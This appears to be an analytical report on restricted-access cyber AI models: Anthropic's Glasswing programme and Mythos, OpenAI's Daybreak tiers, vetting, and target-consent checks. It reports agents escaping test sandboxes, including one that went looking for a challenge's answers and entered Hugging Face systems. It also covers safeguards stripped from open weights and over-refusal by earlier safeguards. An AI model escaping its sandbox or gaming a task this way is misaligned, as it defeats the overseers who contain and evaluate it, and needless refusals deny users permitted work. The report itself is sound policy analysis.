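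The tiers are only as reliable as the tests used to assign them, and Zhuo and colleagues concede that current tests leave out important steps such as chaining exploits together. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Assigning tiers by Cybench results would have put both agents in the same tier, even though ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent on the live network.

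Isolation can fail as well. Happe and colleagues describe incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The agent that entered Hugging Face was supposed to solve a hacking challenge but went looking for the answers instead. If two of the richest AI companies couldn't contain their agents, a university lab would probably struggle too.

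Zhuo and colleagues give these duties to "organizations" and do not say who would inspect the ranges, check the tiers or punish a team that released an agent early. A company could impose the rules on its own staff. Universities could set up review boards like those for dangerous biology, an idea that Happe and colleagues raise, and funders could require approval for grants. None of these would bind an independent programmer with an open-weight model. Governments could go further, but only within their own borders. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls fail once others can copy, steal or rebuild a model. The same is true of their attack agent, so at best their plan would give defenders a head start.

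Developers probably also cannot keep a defensive agent from attacking. To repair a flaw and check the repair, an agent has to find the flaw, understand what triggers it, and show that the trigger no longer works. The same trigger still works on every unpatched machine, and turning it into an exploit may take little extra effort. Anyone can also ask such an agent to look for flaws in open-source software that other people run. If the developer has released the model's weights, retraining on a small set of examples can undo its refusals, as Zhuo and colleagues point out about aligned models in general.

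Developers can partly separate repair from attack. A repair agent doesn't need to steal passwords, move between machines or hide from defenders, so its developer can leave out the tools and training for those jobs. The developer could also keep the agent on its own servers, restrict it to code that users can show they maintain, and return patches without the input that triggers the bug. Or it could withhold the agent and send the patches to the software's maintainers under the usual disclosure rules. These limits would make the agent less useful to both criminals and the hospital's tester.

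## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given first to selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic attributed the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic could not separate the model's hacking ability from its coding ability, so it withheld the whole model and let selected defenders use it through Project Glasswing.

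*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes three of the model's discoveries. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let outsiders crash any machine running it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also chained several flaws in Linux so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Maintainers had already fixed all of these. Anthropic said the model had found thousands more, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

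Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models soon and feared that some would release them without safeguards. It wanted defenders to repair important software before that happened. Such a head start helps only if the fixes arrive before attackers get a similar model, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of whether the plan worked.

### Partners and terms

Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, and Anthropic counted itself as the twelfth. Nine were large technology or security companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

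Partners could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, test programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days. When it added more partners in June, it said each would have to meet its security requirements before getting access, but the announcement doesn't list them.

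Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for partners. Once these ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since it sets their price. Partners could use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, but the open-source volunteers who would have to deal with many of the reports got much less.

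### A breach on the first day

Despite the restriction, members of a private Discord group were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined his access with information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was hosted. The group was still using the model when the story came out about two weeks later, though reportedly not for attacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no sign of any effect on its core systems.

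Neither account suggests that the group obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But a provider has to notice intruders before it can remove them, and this group had access for about two weeks.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded, without offering evidence, that China must already have gained access. A state agency would certainly have more resources than a chat group. His first point matters more for the programme's design, because every new partner adds employees and contractors whom Anthropic does not manage.

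### How big was the jump?

The case for withholding the model depends on how much better it was than the models anyone could already use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research institute that tracks AI progress, treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills.

There is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a jump in exploit capability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one partners received. Several of the tests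 were also too easy to show a difference between them. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation and also found a step up over earlier models.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of published flaws of high or critical severity in the software of 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits, so people were also searching much harder. Mozilla offers a closer comparison. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But nobody has shown that Mozilla put the same effort into both searches.

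The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, benefited much less. They had already checked their code with several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

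Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview was probably better at this because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That saves reviewers time, partly because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. To measure the rest of the difference, someone would have to give an older model the same code and budget.

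If Epoch AI is right, the biggest improvement was in the skill that makes a model most useful to an intruder. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from the public, but it also suggests that the partners could have found many of the same flaws with a public model if someone had paid for the search.

### From fifty partners to a public model

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, as well as hardware makers, and many of the partners maintained code that others relied on. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

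In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later, on 9 June, it released one, Fable 5, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the launch post, describes safeguards that sent some of Fable 5's requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was for approved users. Anthropic had either nearly finished the safeguards by 2 June or decided to accept weaker ones than it had described.

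The original partners therefore had nine weeks before the public got a model of the same class, while the 150 new ones had a week at most, and less if they still had to meet the security requirements. The partners kept an advantage after that because they could use a model that refused less of their work. The size of their advantage over attackers depended on how well Fable 5's safeguards held. A US export order then temporarily suspended access to both models.

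In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's abilities without giving customers the model itself. SecurityWeek reported that the company's Claude Security product had started using Mythos 5 to scan code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers could scan only code they owned, and a person had to approve each fix. These limits resemble those a developer could put on a repair agent, though the customer still learns where the flaws are. In October the Glasswing partners moved into one tier of a larger access programme.

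Anthropic released new versions of both models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, on 10 November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic said Fable's safeguards were as strong as before. If so, the older safeguards had been blocking many harmless requests.

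On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays. He said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The six weeks in Johnson's headline refer to this training delay.

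In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic had decided alone in June whether its safeguards were good enough, and under such a law companies would no longer make that decision by themselves.

### Found, confirmed, reported and patched

Project Glasswing produced two sets of results, which news reports often mix. The partners searched their own software, and Anthropic searched open-source software.

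Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. In October Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that more than 33,000 verified flaws, including some from open-source scans, were high or critical. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey, but partners with good results may have been more likely to answer.

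These are counts of flaws found or verified. Anthropic did not give a matching total for flaws fixed, and there are only examples: Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws, and one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches.

The open-source results are easier to check, because Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives a separate figure for each stage. A model first flags a candidate finding, which outside security firms then try to reproduce and confirm. Anthropic reports it to the maintainer, who may release a patch. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

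| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 of 1,752 checked (only flaws the model rated high or critical) | 6,009 of 6,376 checked |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures cover all Claude models, so Mythos Preview doesn't account for all of the increase. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without review, so the stages aren't a simple sequence. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through the outside firms, which means more than 4,000 findings the firms had confirmed had not been sent that way. Other people had already reported some of these flaws, but many were waiting for someone to write them up.

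By November maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. In May Anthropic attributed the low figure partly to most reports still being within the 90-day disclosure window. That was reasonable, but the window for those 1,596 reports had closed by late August. Even if every patch released by 2 November had been for one of them, 967 (61%) would still have had no known fix after more than five months. Some of these were probably not real flaws, since Anthropic had reported 1,129 suspected flaws without review by that date. Anthropic also misses some unannounced patches.

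Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The estimate is crude because some reports need no patch, but it shows why Anthropic now describes human review and repair as the bottleneck.

The bottleneck is less severe where the people who find a flaw also own the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did not have to convince a volunteer that a flaw was real or wait until the volunteer had time to fix it. Anthropic hasn't said how serious these flaws were, but paying people to fix flaws may protect more users than giving defenders a stronger model.

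### A lower count of fixes

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published much lower figures in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Garrity took these numbers from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one, while the figure of 629 comes from the dashboard's summary.

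The two sources already disagreed in September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Maintainers had released 208 more patches by November according to the dashboard, but only 15 more according to the ledger. The ledger may be slow to show fixes because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. Garrity has also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the ledger's number of fixes, which suggests that 217 is too low. But outsiders can't check the dashboard's higher figure flaw by flaw, and Anthropic could resolve the discrepancy by reconciling its records.

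Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. This makes the result look worse than it is, because nobody had checked most of those findings or reported them to maintainers. The share of reported flaws that maintainers patched is a fairer measure of repair. The unchecked findings are still a drawback of the programme, because nobody can fix a flaw that Anthropic knows about but hasn't reported.

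Someone else may find the flaw in the meantime. By September, maintainers had patched at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates then rose from 2 to more than 1,650 in two months. Garrity thinks other researchers were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, though some duplicates may be flaws Claude found twice. If he is even partly right, attackers could have found some of them too.

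### How maintainers coped

By May, several open-source maintainers had told Anthropic they had no capacity left, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports from other people. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

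Anthropic responded with more money and a different way of sorting reports. In August it created a fund of $35 million in credits. The Next Web (2026) reported that the grants would support patching widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways others could copy, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. This suited the problem better than more scanning, though the credits cover only the use of a model and don't pay maintainers for their time.

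In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, though Anthropic's dashboard put the number at 3,225 in November. Both changes shorten Anthropic's queue by giving more of the checking to maintainers.

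Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. Of the 34 he had worked through by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor ones and nine still needed a decision. Anthropic reports on its dashboard that 94.2% of checked findings were real. Both results can be true because the 94.2% applies only to findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that others had already reported or that the maintainer did not consider worth fixing. According to the dashboard, 63% of the reports that maintainers received had skipped that review. Other projects may get a higher share of useful reports, because curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world.

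Maintainers and the model often disagreed about severity too. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger in September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This gap is a reason for caution about any total of "high- or critical-severity" flaws. Anthropic didn't say in its May update who rated the 10,000 flaws that partners found. An exaggerated rating can lead a maintainer with little time to fix a minor flaw before a dangerous one.

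### Proving a discovery without revealing it

Anthropic could not publish the details of unpatched flaws, but it wanted to show that it had found them, so it published a hash of each finding. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string. If Anthropic later publishes the full description, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the string matches.

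Anthropic publishes each finding in the ledger in stages. Before notifying the maintainer, it posts only the hash and a date. After the report goes out, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays in the ledger with a note, so it cannot quietly delete its mistakes. By November, 419 findings had that note.

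A matching hash proves that Anthropic did not rewrite the description after publishing the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious. Readers can't check that until the details are published. The dates are even weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and they can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. An outside timestamp for each entry would easily fix this.

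In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to the secrecy in the May results. He wrote that Anthropic was asking people to trust it and that something about the data seemed "fishy". The hashes resolve only part of his objection. Anthropic had good reason to hide where the unpatched flaws were, but it could have published more totals, such as the number of flaws each partner had fixed, without helping an attacker.

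### Who got protected, and who decided

Critics also complained that Glasswing favoured large companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, described the programme as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. A newsletter from the legal-data company HaystackID argued that defenders outside the programme faced the new threat without access to the model.

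Anthropic replies that fixing widely used software protects everyone who runs it. The hospital in the earlier example doesn't need access to Mythos Preview if the maker of its web server finds the flaw and releases a patch. But the hospital still has to install the patch, and it gets no help with software it wrote itself or bought from a small supplier.

The lack of coverage for small suppliers may be the larger gap. Carlini and colleagues thought obscurity gave them some protection, which cheap AI now threatens. Anthropic selected most of its June partners because an attack on them could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out the programs whose risk has changed most. Anthropic's scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects reached some smaller maintainers, who then had to deal with the reports.

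It is also uncomfortable that a private company chose whom to protect. Anthropic talked to US officials about the model but decided for itself which companies and countries would get access first. Its June announcement gives a general criterion but doesn't list the new partners or anyone Anthropic turned away. Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism. At launch it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. It had about 200 partners, but said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access.

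Anthropic was probably the only organisation that could choose the recipients quickly in April, because nobody else had tested the model much. That excuse weakens as the programme goes on. Giving the model to everyone at once would also have been a choice about who bears the risk, and small organisations with no security staff would probably have fared worst.

### Was the danger good marketing?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his opinion needs support from people with less to gain. Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic described a powerful model but would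 not let outsiders evaluate it. Wiblin had made an alarmed video about the model, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%.

Outside groups, including the UK institute and the security company XBOW, evaluated the model. Epoch AI's review of their results supports Schneier's doubts about finding flaws, but not a general charge of exaggeration, because the model's ability to write exploits had improved greatly. Anthropic's claim would have been more accurate and less dramatic if the company had presented finding flaws and writing exploits separately.

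Garrity adds that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws he traced to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the model was harmless. Attackers leave most published flaws unused, as the data behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System showed, and Anthropic tried to get these flaws fixed before anyone else learned of them. The number could be low because that effort worked or because the flaws weren't very useful. Either way, it is little help in judging what criminals would have done with the model itself.

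Caution and commercial interest favored the same decisions for most of 2026. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising for the company that built it, and Glasswing put that model in front of some of the world's largest software buyers. Anthropic gave up public sales for nine weeks but may have gained customers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The November pause, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, looks like such a sacrifice. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the pause to cost the company much, though this doesn't show why Anthropic paused.

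## Identity checks and access tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners itself, but a vetted-access programme takes applications, so the provider needs a routine way to tell a penetration tester from a criminal posing as one. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and has since made it part of a product line called Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first loosened safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October, Anthropic added its stronger Mythos models.

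### From application to use

Applicants must first prove their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a government photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Because a valid ID does not rule out criminal intent, the provider also asks for evidence of security work, such as a past test report or public credit for finding a flaw.

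OpenAI and Anthropic also require phishing-resistant logins for at least some users, because anyone who takes over an approved account gets its privileges. A hardware security key, for example, checks the website's address before it responds, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse.

The provider loosens its safeguards only after these checks. It can relax the classifier for an approved account without changing the model. But the model may also refuse requests because its developer trained it to, and the provider generally has to train another version to remove those refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the company removed the outer guardrails on its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved users. Sol still refused some requests, such as attacks on live systems, so OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to accept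 more of them.

In most organisations, approval takes effect only once an administrator assigns the access to particular staff or projects. The provider then monitors how they use it. Anthropic keeps a record of the work to check for misuse, and people review some of the alerts its automated systems raise. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

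### OpenAI's programme from February to November

In the February version of Trusted Access, OpenAI checked individuals' identities automatically and gave a few organisations more permissive models. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more tiers. Customers in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI said it aimed to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models.

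This came a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It did not name Anthropic, but Altman's remark about "fear-based marketing" strongly suggested that he disapproved of Anthropic's approach. Yet on 7 May OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber*, 2026).

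OpenAI decided centrally who could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, but it had already released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, whereas Anthropic had withheld a whole model. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive and not much more capable, so a defender left out of the preview could still use a model of about the same capability for work the safeguards allowed. The difference between the companies shrank in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for approved users.

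OpenAI illustrated its three levels of access with two linked requests. The first was for a working demonstration of a published flaw in a common web framework. GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards refused or offered safer help, such as a version scanner. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The second request was to test the exploit on a live machine. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack on the live machine and demonstrated it against a local test server. The hospital's tester would need GPT-5.5-Cyber's level of access, because the job is to find out whether the real web server is open to attack.

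On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for penetration tests and advanced vulnerability research. GPT-5.6-Cyber came with Red. OpenAI published another comparison, in which it asked four set-ups for a program that would get past a Mac's password prompts and read the login cookies saved by a browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, although OpenAI had reserved it for vetted users.

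OpenAI also measured how often each model completed requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. This small difference shows that the model's own training stopped nearly all of these requests, with or without the outer guardrails. The test covered only work that Blue is not meant for, and OpenAI gave no matching figure for ordinary defensive requests. A request may also count as completed even if the answer is wrong.

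GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but it scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed the lower score to shorter reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test under the standard limit of 300 turns. In August, Red therefore mainly gave organisations permission rather than a more capable model overall.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the shrinking of Blue

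By November the restricted model was also much more capable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the security training from that of a newer underlying model. On a test OpenAI gave to both GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, the score rose less steeply, from 32.1% to 48.5%. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical on its own scale, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

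OpenAI plans to eventually offer GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers, but currently requires separate approval for it. OpenAI's current rules for the other models are as follows.

| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier general models | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
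| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

In August, the Blue tier loosened the safeguards on OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it now changes nothing on the two GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI had a reason to be stricter, having delayed GPT-6.2 Astra in the summer when the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. But individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher who passes every check gets the same refusals from Astra as someone who never applied.

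### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. All three tiers include Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models and differ in how far Anthropic loosens their safeguards. The current rules, from Anthropic, are these:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
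| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Users | No default limit; an individual's access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |
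| US government's part | None stated | None stated | Works with Anthropic on the review of each application |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |

Anthropic bans some uses in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last ban applies only to people who admit their intent. The ban on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops responding, also affects honest testers. For example, a hospital could not use Claude to test whether its appointment system would survive one.

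Hospitals and most other operators of critical infrastructure belong in Defense Access, because Anthropic reserves Specialized Access for teams that attack such systems to test them. An outside testing firm hired by a company has to apply for its own approval.

### A small testing firm applies

Suppose the hospital hires a firm of six testers that wants to use Claude to attack the old web server. The firm needs Red Team Access, which requires an Enterprise account or access bought through Anthropic's API. A firm on a Team plan can get only Defense Access. One administrator applies for the whole company and supplies its registration details and proof of identity.

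A well-known firm would need only one proof of its work in its own name. This could be full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), a testing accreditation, authority to issue the public CVE numbers that identify flaws, or a recent credit for finding a numbered flaw. Our firm has none of these, so it has to take the longer route for small companies. It shows that it has been registered for at least a year and advertises testing services, names two testers with certificates in offensive security, and sends a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

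This route is reasonably open to small firms, though a six-month-old company would fail the one-year rule even if its founders were excellent testers. It could still qualify by finding a flaw and reporting it under the company's name, which is a better test of skill than the company's age.

The security conditions may be harder to meet. The firm has to attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, replaces its API keys at least every seven days, controls its staff's devices, restricts outgoing network traffic and runs background checks. A big consultancy probably does most of this already. A six-person firm whose staff work on their own laptops would have to buy and manage new ones.

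The firm submits the application and can't change it afterwards. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits for the rest. Anthropic currently takes at least two weeks to approve the firm for Red Team Access, and the approval covers only tests of the firm's own systems. To test the hospital's server, the firm has to apply again to offer a "managed service". It explains who will operate the model and what clients will receive, and names a company officer who signs off. That review takes about another week. The hospital may receive only a report that the testers have checked, and it never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

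By Anthropic's targets, the firm therefore waits about three weeks before it can use the model on a client. That delay hardly affects a test planned months ahead, but it is a serious problem when a client calls the firm in after a break-in. Defense Access covers that work and has a two-day target, but the firm would still need the extra week for permission to serve clients, so it should apply in advance.

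Once everything is approved, the administrator creates a separate workspace for the testers. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 users. If the firm exceeds that limit, the usual safeguards apply again in all its workspaces until the number of users is back within it.

The same firm would face different limits at OpenAI. OpenAI allows Daybreak for systems that a user has explicit permission to test, but not for work offered to customers. It refers firms that want to offer such work to its partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners such as Accenture, IBM, KPMG and the testing firm NCC Group. These partners may use Blue or Red for their clients under safeguards that can include an agreed scope, logging and human oversight. Smaller firms can ask to join, but OpenAI's published rules have no list of accepted evidence like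 the one our firm used at Anthropic.

### Has the target agreed?

Everything the firm has submitted so far is about the firm itself and doesn't show that the hospital has consented. Without that consent, the attack isn't a penetration test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI's rules forbid tests without permission. But neither company describes any check of individual targets, so they mostly rely on the tester's word.

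A dishonest employee of the firm could enter another hospital's address, and the request would look the same. In OpenAI's published example, GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack without first requesting information about who owned the live machine. The address was only a placeholder, and OpenAI may set limits on targets elsewhere. But OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that broader access would require more confidence about which systems people target and whether they have permission.

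OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should make the model less likely to stray into a third party's system, as the OpenAI agent did at Hugging Face, but it doesn't prevent a user from including such a system in the scope.

Providers could check consent for some targets. Anthropic already makes applicants who use a cloud service run a command in their cloud account to prove that they administer it. The hospital could place a code from the provider on its web server, and the provider's software would attack only machines that had one. This would work best when the provider runs the whole test on its own systems, and it would not help with an exploit that the user saves and runs elsewhere. It also would not suit every honest test, since some systems belong to suppliers who won't install anything. But it would stop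 the simplest abuse, and for tests of public websites it would take the honest tester a few minutes.

### Stolen and borrowed accounts

From 1 June, OpenAI required stronger login protection for individuals who used its most permissive models. From 1 September, it required all individuals in Daybreak to use hardware keys. To use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, an organisation must also send its requests from approved network addresses, so a stolen API key alone is not enough to gain access.

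Anthropic has been slower to strengthen the login requirements for its lowest tier, Defense Access. Until 15 December 2026, this tier accepts any form of multi-factor login, including kinds that a fake login page can defeat, and API keys that last up to a week. After that date, it will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting API keys. Until then, the seven-day limit keeps someone who copies a key from using it unnoticed for months.

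Anthropic can enforce some of these rules directly. Its console keeps a workspace inactive if the key settings are wrong. But Anthropic can't easily see whether a firm ran background checks, so it relies on the firm's attestation.

A strong login also does little against someone who is entitled to log in. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview relied on a member's job at a contractor, and the staff of a front company like Conti's would be logging in to their own account. Limits on users per organisation reduce the number of people who could misuse their access, but the total can still be large. If 200 organisations each filled their 25 places in Specialized Access, 5,000 people would have it.

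### Defenders who get blocked

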